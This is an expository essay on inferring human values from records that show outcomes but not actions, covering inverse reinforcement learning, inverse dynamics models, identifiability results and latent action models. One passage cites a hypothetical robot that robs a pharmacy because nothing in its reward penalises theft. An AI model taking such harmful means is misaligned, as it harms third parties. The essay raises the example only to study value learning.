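# What value learning loses when it sees outcomes but not the actions behind them

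## Records of behaviour without actions

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want, usually from what they do, so that a machine can act on it. It matters to AI safety because human values are hard to write down as instructions, while records of behaviour are plentiful. A large share of those records, especially video, shows how the world changed but not which actions people chose. Outcome-only learning means inferring rewards or values from such records, which may consist of the states people ended in, the states they passed through, or video of those states.

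### States, actions and rewards

Most of the work rests on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow it through economics and machine learning, which use the same parts under different names:

- A state is a description of the world at one moment, as detailed as the model in use makes it. For a driver it might be the car's position and direction.
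- An action is what the person chooses to do in a state. In the model it is one option from a fixed list.
- The transition function, T(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s.
- A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state.
- A reward function is a numerical score for states, R(s), or for states and actions, R(s,a). It stands for what the person wants.

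In the model, people try to make their total reward over time large, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

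Suppose a commuter can drive to work by the motorway in 20 minutes or along the river in 24, and a log shows the river road on 73% of mornings. If only minutes counted, the commuter would take the motorway nearly every day. A common version of the model allows for some randomness by setting the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equal to the difference in value between the choices. Here log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. If each minute of driving scores −1, the river road must have a bonus of about 5, with four points to make up for the lost time and one more to account for the preference. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger application in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

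A machine could instead copy the commuter's turns. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares copying with inverse reinforcement learning, using the example of an expert's routes across a city. Copied turns are of little use once the river road closes, but a reward function still ranks the open roads. Ng and Russell, in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". However, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the log is complete.

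### Four kinds of record

The commuter's log included the choice itself, but many records contain less. The table ranks four kinds of record from least to most revealing, using a walker on a circular path as the example.

| Record | Contents | What it shows of the walker |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The state in which the episode finishes | Where the walker stopped |
| State frequencies | The share of time spent in each state | How long the walker spent at each point, in no order |
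| State sequence | The ordered list of states | Which way round the walker went |
| State-action sequence | Each state, with the action taken in it | Whether the walker stepped forward or the wind did the pushing |

The example of the circular path comes from *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019), a survey of how machines can learn to reproduce behaviour from state sequences or video without action labels. Two agents go round a ring at the same speed, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Both spend equal time at every point, so counts of how often each agent visits each point are the same, even though the agents move in opposite directions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone fixed this in their own algorithm by comparing pairs of successive states instead of single states.

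The ranking is only approximate at the bottom. A state sequence contains both the end state and how often each state occurred, but a frequency table does not always show which state came last.

What separates a state sequence from a full log is clearest in a robot. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, describe a person who guides a robot's arm through a task by hand. The robot can record the angles of its joints, which are states, and the turning forces on them, which are actions. Write μ(s,a,s') for how often the person is in state s, takes action a and lands in s'. A record of states alone contains only the total over all actions:

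μ(s,s') = Σₐ μ(s,a,s')

A record without actions shows the total for each move, but not how that total was split between the actions behind it. No information is lost when only one action could have produced the move.

### Where video belongs

Video is the closest of these records to a state sequence, but it can hold less or more than one. It can hold less than a true state sequence because a frame shows only part of the state of the world, and more than a coarse one because it shows people in the middle of doing things. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, note that a camera worn by a person often captures the hands, the objects, the order of the steps and the changes that each step makes. It records no commands that a robot could execute, and the images cannot fully determine forces and contacts. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, likewise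 states that human video adds motion, contact and temporal order to what still images offer, but no executable commands.

Whether a video "lacks actions" depends on what counts as an action. If washing and chopping vegetables count, the actions are visible in the video. *SERUM* (2026) describes software that labels first-person video at this level without human annotation and also infers the wearer's intentions. Once it has inferred that the person is finding their way somewhere, it relabels "looking at a phone" as "checking map directions". This helps predict what the person will do next, but it is a little circular for value learning, because the action label now depends on a guess about the goal that value learning is meant to find.

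Records of behaviour usually leave out the actions if these are defined as keypresses or muscle forces. OpenAI faced this problem when it trained a program to play Minecraft from online videos. It wrote that such videos provide "a record of what happened but not precisely how it was achieved", because the viewer cannot tell which keys the player pressed or how the mouse moved.

Some of the missing information about force is becoming available. *FACT* (2026) calls the large first-person collections "largely force-blind" and provides 2,000 hours of people handling objects, recorded with measured touch forces. *VidForce* (2026) estimates force from third-person film, after training on recordings for which instruments had measured it. Force matters for learning values as well as for robotics, because a hand on someone's arm may be steadying them or dragging them. Better image analysis cannot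 fill other gaps. A tap on a phone may pay a bill or ignore a message, and somebody may have given permission off camera, or the decisive event may have happened just outside the frame.

### Why researchers want it anyway

Video is cheap and plentiful. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that one startup, Memories.ai, gathered more than a million hours of first-person film in the first month of its platform's trial. Some of its customers ask for wrist cameras, because a head camera can miss the moment when a hand touches an object. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people, according to Yi's *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026). The article describes a garment worker who gets an extra ten yuan an hour for wearing a camera at her sewing machine. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal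 their jobs* (2026) describes a woman in a textile factory in southern India who wore a camera while packing aprons and had not been told what the film was for.

The film does help robots learn skills. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), training on about 15,000 hours of human video without action labels raised a robot model's success rate from 3.15% to 9.45%, though the model still failed about nine times in ten. These projects use the garment worker's film to teach robots how to fold and stitch cloth, not to learn what she cares about.

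Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, consider learning values from records of behaviour that don't include actions. They note that almost any trace of human behaviour is potential data for inverse reinforcement learning, including YouTube videos, history books and the logs of social networks. But they object that the standard method assumes that the transition function is known and that the data come as pairs of states and actions. Both assumptions are reasonable when an expert parks a car, since instruments can log the steering and braking and a simulator can supply the transition function, but neither holds for a YouTube video.

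The mathematics makes plain how much depends on this. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans set out, the learner starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and updates it on the log:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

Every factor in the product contains a recorded action. Without the actions, the best available substitute is the probability of the next state, Σₐ T(s'|s,a) π_R(a|s), where π_R is the policy of a person whose reward function is R. This sum pools every action that could have led to s'. To compute it, the learner also needs the transition function T, which the video does not supply. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, points out that a learner given neither T nor the actions may not even be able to tell a person's choice from a chance event.

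Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames show only a fraction of what is going on in the cockpit and often jump forward in time. The actions can be as small as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot. Suppose that someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is an action that reveals something about the pilot's values is a contested question about the mind. A program that recognises actions will label the blow anyway, and so build in an answer that no one has argued for.

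Recognition software has improved a great deal since Steinhardt and Evans wrote, and it may well detect the nod now. But a sharper picture of the blow would still not show whether the pilot chose it or it was a reflex. They find computer use more promising, since a website can store both what was on the screen and every click. However, such logs cover only what people do at a computer, and many people do little there.

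### Two senses of "without actions"

The phrase can describe the data or the reward function, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Ng and Russell's original problem shows the difference. In their basic case the learner knows the person's entire policy, so the data include actions in full. Yet the reward function is R(s), a score for states alone. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the key step of their proof. A person in state s picks the action with the highest value of

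R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where V(s') is the total reward that the person can expect from s' onwards and γ is the discount on later rewards. R(s) is the same whichever action the person picks, so it drops out of the comparison. The choice then carries information about where the person wants to get to, and the reward function assigns no score to the act of getting there.

Conversely, a learner with only dashboard film of the commuter could fit a reward function R(s,a) that penalises illegal turns, if it could estimate the turns. Missing actions reduce the evidence for the reward function but don't restrict what it can express. Defining the reward over states alone does restrict this, though less than it seems, because a state can include traces of an action, such as a fine on the driver's record.

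### The medicine and the till

A camera in a pharmacy might cover the shelf and the door but not the till. The film shows a customer taking a box from the shelf, walking out of view and reappearing at the door with it. The customer may have paid, or may have walked straight past the till.

Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two options, and that both always lead to the door. The probability of what the camera recorded is then

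π(pay) × 1 + π(take without paying) × 1 = 1,

whether 99% of customers pay or 1% do. Another thousand hours of film leaves it at 1. In the language of statistics, the rate of payment is not identifiable: even unlimited data of this kind would not fix it. A human viewer would still bet that the customer paid and would usually be right, but that confidence comes from knowing about shops. The film contributes nothing to it. Nor is the missing piece purely an action. The money in the till is part of the state of the world, and a second camera pointed at the cash drawer could settle the matter without a log of anybody's choices.

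This film raises three worries about learning from outcomes alone. One is that the learner can mistake what people intended. The customer may have wanted exactly this medicine, or picked up the wrong box, or meant to pay and forgotten. A record of actions would not resolve every such case. For example, Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk.

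The learner may also ignore how people achieved a result. If the learned score depends only on whether medicine reaches the person who needs it, stealing the medicine scores the same as buying it, although most people would say the difference matters.

The third is that a machine acting on the learned score will use harmful means, where a means is anything it does or brings about to reach a further result. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech give an early example in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). A robot has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. It can wait in line and pay, or it can rob the pharmacy and run. Unless something in its reward counts against robbery, robbery is the fastest and cheapest way. A robot that learned its reward from the shop's camera could end up in the same position. But if the reward also covers the shopkeeper's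 losses, or if the designers forbid theft outright, the robot can have good reason to pay even without knowing how the customers behaved.

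## When a change of state reveals the action

Some records lose no information when the actions are left out. In chess, different legal moves from the same position always lead to different positions, so a reader who has only the successive diagrams of the board can work out every move.

A change of state does not always reveal the action behind it. Suppose a record shows only that a ladder was in a neighbour's shed in the morning and against another house in the afternoon. Whoever moved it may have asked first or may have taken it without asking.

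### Working back from the change to the action

An inverse dynamics model estimates which action led from one state to the next. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, define it by Bayes' rule:

P(a|s,s') = T(s'|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b T(s'|s,b) π(b|s)

The numerator is the chance that action a produces the change times the chance that the person picks a. The denominator is the sum of this product over every available action b, so the probabilities add up to one.

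In chess, T is 1 for one move and 0 for all the others, so the policy π cancels and the formula gives the same answer for a beginner as for a grandmaster. For the ladder, suppose the neighbour always says yes, so asking and taking both put the ladder against the house. T is then 1 for both actions, and the formula returns π. If the borrower asks 90% of the time, the probability that they asked is 90%, but that figure can't be learned from the record, just as it couldn't be learned from the pharmacy film.

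The dependence remains even when the change of state gives partial evidence about the action. If the neighbour refuses half of all requests, a moved ladder counts somewhat against the borrower having asked. For a borrower who asks 90% of the time, the probability that they asked this time falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. For one who asks half the time, it falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50), or about 33%. So whenever two actions can produce the same change, the right inverse dynamics model differs from person to person, and a learner cannot fit it without knowing something about the policy it is trying to discover.

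### How much the missing actions can hide

Yang and colleagues worked out the size of the loss for an imitator that tries to behave like an expert. They measure mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, and large when P often produces things that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Write μ_I and μ_E for how often the imitator and the expert visit each combination of states and actions, with later steps counting slightly less. If both face the same transition function, then

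D(μ_I(s,a)‖μ_E(s,a)) = D(μ_I(s,s')‖μ_E(s,s')) + D(μ_I(a|s,s')‖μ_E(a|s,s'))

The left side is the total mismatch in behaviour. It equals the mismatch in state changes plus the disagreement between the two inverse dynamics models. A record without actions shows only the first of these.

The proof factors the frequency of a full step, μ(s,a,s'), in two ways. First, it equals μ(s,a) times T(s'|s,a). T is the same for the imitator and the expert, so it cancels in the ratio of their frequencies, and the mismatch over full steps equals the mismatch over state-action pairs. Second, μ(s,a,s') equals μ(s,s') times μ(a|s,s'). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same mismatch splits into the two terms on the right.

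A divergence is never negative, so an imitator that matches the expert's state-action frequencies also matches the expert's state changes, but one that matches the state changes may not match the state-action frequencies. Yang and colleagues conclude that nothing is lost when only one action could have produced each change of state, because the imitator's and expert's inverse dynamics models then both give that action a probability of 1.

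Take one step of the ladder case, again with a neighbour who always agrees. The expert asks 90% of the time and takes the ladder without asking 10% of the time, while the imitator does each half the time. The ladder moves every time for both of them, so the visible mismatch is zero. The hidden mismatch is

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the expert always asked, any imitator that ever failed to ask would have an infinite hidden mismatch, while its visible mismatch would still be zero.

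These figures measure how often behaviour differs, not how much the difference matters. The hidden mismatch would also be 0.51 nats if the expert carried the ladder on the right shoulder 90% of the time and the imitator chose a shoulder at random.

### Two algorithms from 2018

Researchers had built imitators that learn without recorded actions before Yang's theorem appeared. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, fill in the missing actions and then copy them:

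1. The learner acts at random in its own environment and logs each state, action and next state.
2. It fits an inverse dynamics model to this log, using only the parts of the state that describe its own body, so that the model can serve for many tasks.
3. For each pair of successive states in the expert's record, it adopts the action that the model rates most probable.
4. It trains a policy to predict these guessed actions from the states, as though the expert had supplied them.

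If the learner can practise further, it runs the new policy, adds the results to its log and repeats the process. In simulated control tasks, competing algorithms that were given the expert's actions needed at least 40 times as many interactions with the environment to match its performance.

The method works when the body's movement reveals the action. With the ladder, it fails at the third step. A learner that acts at random asks about half the time, so its inverse dynamics model, which reflects its own behaviour, gives asking and taking about equal probability. If taking happens to be slightly more common in the log, the learner labels every one of the expert's loans as taking. Another round makes the error worse, because the learner now practises only taking and its new log contains nothing else. Yang and colleagues make the general point that the inverse dynamics model depends on the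 current policy, so the learner cannot have the right model before it has the right policy.

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, avoid guessing actions altogether. Their algorithm trains a policy against a classifier known as the discriminator:

1. The learner runs its policy and stores each pair of successive states.
2. The discriminator learns to give outputs near 1 for the learner's pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
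3. The learner gets more reward for pairs with low outputs, which are those that resemble the expert's, and improves its policy by reinforcement learning.
4. The cycle repeats until the policy stops improving.

On simulated tasks with simple state descriptions, it performed about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, an older algorithm by Ho and Ermon whose discriminator compares pairs of states and actions.

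In the ladder example, both ways of borrowing produce the same pair of states and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the expert's 90%. Torabi and colleagues knew that several policies can share the same state changes and considered this acceptable, since "we are primarily concerned with the effect of the policy on the environment". That is reasonable for a robot learning to walk, but in value learning it means assuming that how people achieve a result does not matter.

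### A maze with interchangeable moves

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this in a small maze. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the target and lost 1 for each ordinary step. They then added moves, such as jumps, that took the agent to the same square as an ordinary step but lost it 5 points. The imitators had no access to the points. The table gives average scores, and the last column is for their proposed algorithm.

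| Ways to make each move | Imitator sees actions | Imitator sees only states | States only, with a bonus for varied behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 49.0 |

When there is only one way to make each move, the missing actions don't lower the imitator's score, as the corollary predicts. When there are eleven, the imitator given only states scores about 58 points lower than it did with one. The imitator given every action also drops 17 points, because the task itself is harder, so only the remaining 41 or so points can be attributed to the missing actions.

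The low scores are close to what random choice among the equivalent moves would produce. A score of about 86 with only ordinary steps implies a path of 13 or 14 steps. An agent that followed this path but picked randomly among the equivalent moves would score about 60, 46 and 37 in the last three rows. The state-only imitator seems to have learned the expert's path but almost nothing about which moves the expert chose along it.

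The bonus in the last column comes from a second theorem, which gives an upper limit on the hidden mismatch that gets lower as the imitator's behaviour becomes more varied. The bonus adds no evidence about the expert. For the ladder, it would favour the imitator that asks half the time, whose hidden mismatch is 0.51 nats. It does protect against never asking, which would give a larger hidden mismatch of log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

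### Robots whose motion fixes the force

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, prove that the gap nearly vanishes for a large class of robots. They start from the standard equation of motion:

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u

Here q stands for the joint positions, q̇ for their velocities and q̈ for their accelerations. M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its motion, and G the pull of gravity. The action is u, the torques that the motors apply, and the state consists of q and q̇.

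Suppose a record gives the full state at two moments a short time Δt apart. Dividing the change in velocity by Δt gives the acceleration, and putting that into the equation gives the torque. Only one torque fits, because M is invertible and so different torques in the same state always cause different accelerations. The recovered torque is approximate because the acceleration can change a little between the two moments.

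The proof assumes that the expert and imitator have the same deterministic dynamics and that the record contains every position and velocity. Cheng and colleagues then allow a small, bounded amount of randomness in the dynamics, provided that the policies vary smoothly. A given change of state could then come from any torque within a narrow range. A smooth policy gives all of these torques nearly the same probability, so that probability almost cancels from Bayes' rule.

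They present this as a correction to Yang and colleagues, whose condition they consider too strict to be met in practice. But Yang's corollary requires only that one action alone can produce each change from a given state, and Cheng's proof shows that many robots come close to meeting that condition.

The main disagreement is about experimental results. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Yang and colleagues report a score of 1,021 without actions and 3,250 with them, while Cheng and colleagues report 3,252 without and 3,230 with. Cheng and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to unstable training, and show that rescaling the inputs and stabilizing the discriminator raise the scores considerably. This explanation looks right for the hopping robot, but it cannot explain the maze results, because the equivalent moves there produce identical changes of state and no improvement in training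 could distinguish them.

Equal scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. On a simulated running robot, both of Cheng's imitators reached only about two thirds of the expert's score. Burnwal and colleagues point out that an imitator can earn a similar score while behaving differently from the expert, so most studies do not measure how closely the imitator copies the expert's behavior.

Contact with objects is a further complication, and the equation above has no term for it. Yang and colleagues mention robot hands, in which countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. A hand can hold a rigid cup loosely or tightly without visibly moving.

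### Asking, paying and promising

Even if a camera recorded every joint of the borrower's body, Cheng's result would recover the torques, which are not the actions that matter here. At an auction, a person can raise a hand to bid or to greet a friend, with the same movement in the same place. The model must list the bid and the greeting separately to treat them as different actions, and then two actions lead to the same bodily change.

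A richer state can sometimes distinguish such actions, as a camera on the pharmacy's cash drawer would distinguish paying from stealing. Permission is harder to capture, because the borrower may have asked by telephone the day before, and the request changed only what the neighbour knew and had agreed to. A promise may leave no physical mark. "I'll bring it back tonight" sounds the same whether it is a promise or a forecast, but only a promise creates an obligation to the neighbour. A model can include that obligation in its state even though a camera cannot measure it.

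The assumption of shared dynamics also fails, because the same words can have different effects depending on who says them. A borrower has permission if the owner says "take the ladder", but not if a passer-by says it. Similarly, a household robot that asks to borrow something in its owner's words may get a different answer than its owner would, and it may have no power to make a binding promise on the owner's behalf.

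The neighbour's yes or no is also a large disturbance, unlike a robot's foot landing a few millimetres from where the equation puts it. The smoothness assumption doesn't help either, because asking and taking are separate choices, and a person can always do one and never the other.

### Work since 2025

Much recent work avoids the problem by recording some actions. In a common method, researchers train an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with actions, then use it to label a much larger set without them. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method. OpenAI used it for Minecraft, and others have applied variants to driving and to programs that operate computers.

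Morin and colleagues define the correct inverse dynamics model as the one that the expert's own policy produces. If h(a|s,s') is that model and v(s'|s) is the probability of each next state in the unlabelled recordings, then

π(a|s) = Σ h(a|s,s') v(s'|s),

where the sum runs over next states. For the ladder, v contributes only the fact that the ladder moves. The 90% has to come from h, and so from the recordings in which somebody logged whether the borrower asked.

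The recipe can still save a lot of labelling. Two frames can show that a driver turned left at a junction, while predicting the turn may require knowing where the driver is going. Morin and colleagues argue that inverse dynamics models are often simpler and less random than policies, and so need fewer labelled examples. They also prove that, with unlimited unlabelled recordings, the resulting policy's error is at most that of the inverse dynamics model.

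Their analysis assumes that both sets of recordings come from the same expert policy, which is a strong assumption for social behaviour. Suppose people who agree to have their conversations recorded ask for the ladder 99% of the time, while everyone else asks 60% of the time. A model trained on the volunteers will label 99% of all loans as polite, and more film of the others will not correct this error.

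In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) criticise the assumption that only one action can cause each change of state. They write that this assumption "rarely holds in practice" and that it skews the imitator towards a single action where several would work. In their algorithm, the imitator proposes an action, and a second model, trained on the imitator's own experience in the environment, predicts the next state. Training adjusts the proposal until the prediction matches the expert's record, without trying to label the expert's actions.

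In five test environments, the imitator scored higher than the expert. However, any action that leads to the right next state satisfies the training objective, so taking the ladder still satisfies it as well as asking does. The algorithm no longer needs a unique action for each change of state, but it does not identify which action the expert chose.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that predict how environments respond to actions, also warns that inverse dynamics models become unreliable when outcomes are random or several actions lead to the same one. They can also fail because their training data is too narrow. In an experiment in *IRIS* (2026), a robot received perfect images of the states it should reach next, taken from successful demonstrations, but its success rate still fell by 57.2 percentage points when objects started in arrangements not seen in training. More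 practice can fix this problem, and the proposed remedy is a return to random exploration before the robot learns any particular task.

Other work relaxes the assumption of shared dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues note that even two robots of the same make can differ because of a low battery or a slippery floor, so one may be unable to follow the other's exact path. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) modifies Torabi's adversarial algorithm for robots whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's. The modified algorithm uses the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated changes the robot can perform, and gives those changes more weight in training the discriminator.

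All these learners can experiment in their environment or use some recordings that include actions. A learner that has only video can do neither. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) adds that a moving camera or a busy background also changes the frames, so the learner may not even know which changes the person caused.

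## Telling human choice from chance in video

A learner with only video has neither the actions nor the transition function, so it has to infer whether someone chose each change on the screen or it happened by chance.

### One viewer and one television

Schur illustrates the problem with a film of a television whose channel changes from time to time, while any viewer is out of shot. Suppose the channel changes in 30% of the minutes on film. The set may be faulty and change channel by itself. Or it may work perfectly, with a viewer pressing a remote control in 30% of the minutes. Write p for the share of minutes in which the viewer presses the button, a for the probability that the channel changes after a press, and b for the probability that it changes without one. The film shows only that

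p·a + (1 − p)·b = 0.3

If the set is faulty and ignores the remote, a = b = 0.3 and p can be anything. If the set is perfect, a = 1 and b = 0, so p must be 0.3. A viewer who presses half the time, with an unreliable remote and a slightly faulty set, fits just as well (a = 0.5, b = 0.1). More film would let us measure the 30% more precisely, but one equation cannot determine three unknowns. In the pharmacy film we knew that paying and stealing both lead to the door, but here we don't know the effects of the actions either.

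These explanations imply very different things about the viewer's preferences. In the choice model used earlier for the commuter, a viewer who switches in 30% of the minutes values staying about 0.85 more than switching (log(0.7/0.3)). If the set is faulty and nobody is holding the remote, the film contains no evidence about preferences.

Schur's proof uses a case in which two next states are equally likely. The person might have two actions that each reliably produce a different state, or each action might produce its usual state only three quarters of the time. Someone who picks each action half the time will produce an even split either way. So even a learner given the frequency of each action could not determine how much control the person had.

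### Comparing viewers

Schur's remedy is to record who is watching. If the channel changes far more often for some viewers than for others, and they all have the same set, then the viewers must be doing something to it. In symbols, the film of person e shows

P(s'|s,e) = Σₐ T(s'|s,a) π_e(a|s)

Each person's video is a mixture of the effects of the same actions, in proportions that depend on that person's policy. Schur proves that if the proportions differ enough between people, the videos determine both the effects and the proportions.

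The proof assumes shared dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state has the same effects whoever takes it. It also assumes that the learner knows how many actions there are and that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

The assumptions about identity can easily fail outside a laboratory. Suppose one commuter arrives late on 40% of mornings and another on 10%. A learner that assumes they face the same buses has to attribute the gap to their choices. It may infer that the first commuter cares less about punctuality, even if that commuter just lives on a worse bus route.

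How much people must differ follows from a condition that Schur calls "sufficiently scattered". With k actions, each person's policy in a given state is a list of k probabilities. Adding such lists together, with any non-negative weights, gives a set of points called a cone. The condition requires this cone to contain every point x with

x₁ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) · √(x₁² + … + x_k²)

For two actions, √(k − 1) is 1. Squaring both sides leaves 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0, and since the sum cannot be negative, x₁ and x₂ must both be zero or more. The cone therefore has to cover every pair of non-negative numbers. A viewer who presses with probability p contributes the pair (p, 1 − p), and such pairs cover the whole region only if they include (1, 0) and (0, 1). So one viewer must always press the button and another must never press it. A second part of the condition then holds automatically. Schur requires such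 viewers in every state, whatever is on. With three or more actions, no viewer has to take the same action every time, but for each action there must still be a viewer who never takes it.

Real viewers are rarely so consistent. Suppose the set works perfectly and three viewers press the button in 10%, 30% and 60% of the minutes. Many combinations of a and b fit their films. Schur's rule picks the combination in which the actions' effects differ least, which for two actions means the smallest gap between a and b. To cover all three viewers, that gap must run from b = 0.1 to a = 0.6. The learner would infer that the set changes channel by itself 10% of the time and that the remote fails 40% of the time. It would also infer that the first viewer never presses the button, the second presses it 40% of the time instead of 30%, and the third presses it constantly.

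In this example, the learner attributes the 10% of presses that all the viewers have in common to a fault in the television. The same could happen with a norm that everyone on film follows. If every customer in a shop waits their turn, comparing customers reveals no variation, so the learner has no reason to treat queueing as a choice rather than as part of how shops work. The most widely shared values are therefore among the hardest to find by this method.

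Comparing people doesn't help with the borrowed ladder either, if the neighbour always agrees to lend it. Asking for the ladder and taking it without asking then have the same effect on the ladder, and Schur notes that the films show only the combined probability of actions with the same effect.

Even when the method succeeds, the recovered actions have no names. The learner finds that there are two actions and what effects they have, but not that one of them is pressing a button. If the effects change smoothly across a connected range of states, one set of names applies throughout, and a small amount of labelled data can supply it. Otherwise each region needs its own labels. Schur proposes a training objective for neural networks based on these results, but does not test it.

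### Governors in their last term

Economists have long studied a version of this problem, called moral hazard, in which an employer or a voter sees the results of someone's work but not the effort. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, compare people at different times. An executive close to retirement has less reason to work hard, so how often executives work hard changes over the years. They assume that the effect of hard work on results stays the same. Time is therefore used in the same way as the viewer's identity in Schur, because it affects the choice without affecting what the choice leads to.

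Take people who start from the same state, and suppose each either makes an effort or shirks. Let m₁ be the average result after effort and m₀ the average after shirking. Random noise, with the same distribution every year, is added to both. If a share pₜ of them make an effort in year t, then

meanₜ = pₜ·m₁ + (1 − pₜ)·m₀

varianceₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ)(m₁ − m₀)² + the variance of the noise

The third moment, which measures how lopsided the results are, gives a similar equation. Two years then give six equations in six unknowns: m₁, m₀, the two rates of effort, and the variance and third moment of the noise. For example, suppose the means are 8 and 4, the variances 17 and 25, and the third moments −96 and 48. Then one choice gives 10 on average and the other gives 0, and 80% of people make the first choice in one year and 40% in the other. The equations don't determine which choice is effort, so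 Hu and Xin assume that effort leads to better results.

Unlike Schur, Hu and Xin do not need anyone who always works or always shirks. They assume instead that a choice moves the average result and leaves the random variation around it unchanged. That assumption makes no sense when the result is whether a television channel changes or stays the same. Hu and Xin acknowledge that comparing two periods is not enough when the only record is one variable with two possible values. Two such variables can be enough if each responds to the choice independently of the other.

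Hu and Xin applied the method to 142 US governors between 1950 and 2000, all serving four-year terms and unable to stand for re-election. The data included the logarithm of state spending per person in each year, but not what the governors did. Hu and Xin inferred that the probability of shirking rose from 60% in the first year to 66% in the second, 71% in the third and 78% in the fourth. It rose from 34% to 55% for governors whom voters had re-elected, and from 82% to 97% for those barred from running again after a single term.

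They also estimated how much the governors valued higher spending and disliked effort. This is value learning from outcomes alone, and it worked fairly well in simulations. With 10,000 simulated people, the method estimated the value of the outcome at 0.84 to 0.88 when the true value was 0.80, and the dislike of effort at 0.33 to 0.35 when the true value was 0.30.

The simulated people obeyed the model's assumptions, but governors may not, so the inferred rates of effort are best read as conditional on the model being right. The study defines "effort" as whichever choice tends to raise spending, so a governor who worked hard to cut the budget would count as a shirker. Average spending rose in every year of the term, so the inferred decline in effort is not visible in the raw figures and depends on the model. Near the average level of spending, where most of the data lie, the published coefficients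 imply that spending under effort and under shirking differs by roughly 3%. That is about half the size of a typical random shock, and rounding leaves it unclear which of the two leads to higher spending.

### How a latent action model is trained

Most work on unlabelled video makes fewer explicit assumptions. It uses latent action models, which invent a code, called a latent action, to explain the change between two frames. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, describe the usual procedure, which follows a 2023 system called LAPO:

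1. One network receives two successive frames and produces a short code. It resembles an inverse dynamics model, except that it has no list of real actions to choose from.
2. A second network receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. The code is usually too small to hold a whole frame, so the first network has to compress what changed.
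4. A policy learns to predict the code from the current frame, as if the code were the action.
5. A small decoder, trained on a few recordings with actions, translates codes into real actions.

When only a robot arm moves, the shortest description of the change is usually what the arm did, so the code can closely match the real action. But nothing in the first three steps refers to a person or a choice. Training rewards the code for capturing whatever helps predict the next frame.

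### Why the code may describe the background

In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model in which both networks are linear. The next frame is the current frame plus a change that the agent controls and a change that it doesn't. They prove that if neither change depends on the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore stores the largest sources of variation, whether or not the agent caused them.

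Suppose someone is folding a shirt in front of a television. The folding contributes a variance of 1 to the frames and the television a variance of 4, and the code has room for only one of them. Training will make the code store the television, because that leaves an error of 1, whereas storing the folding would leave an error of 4.

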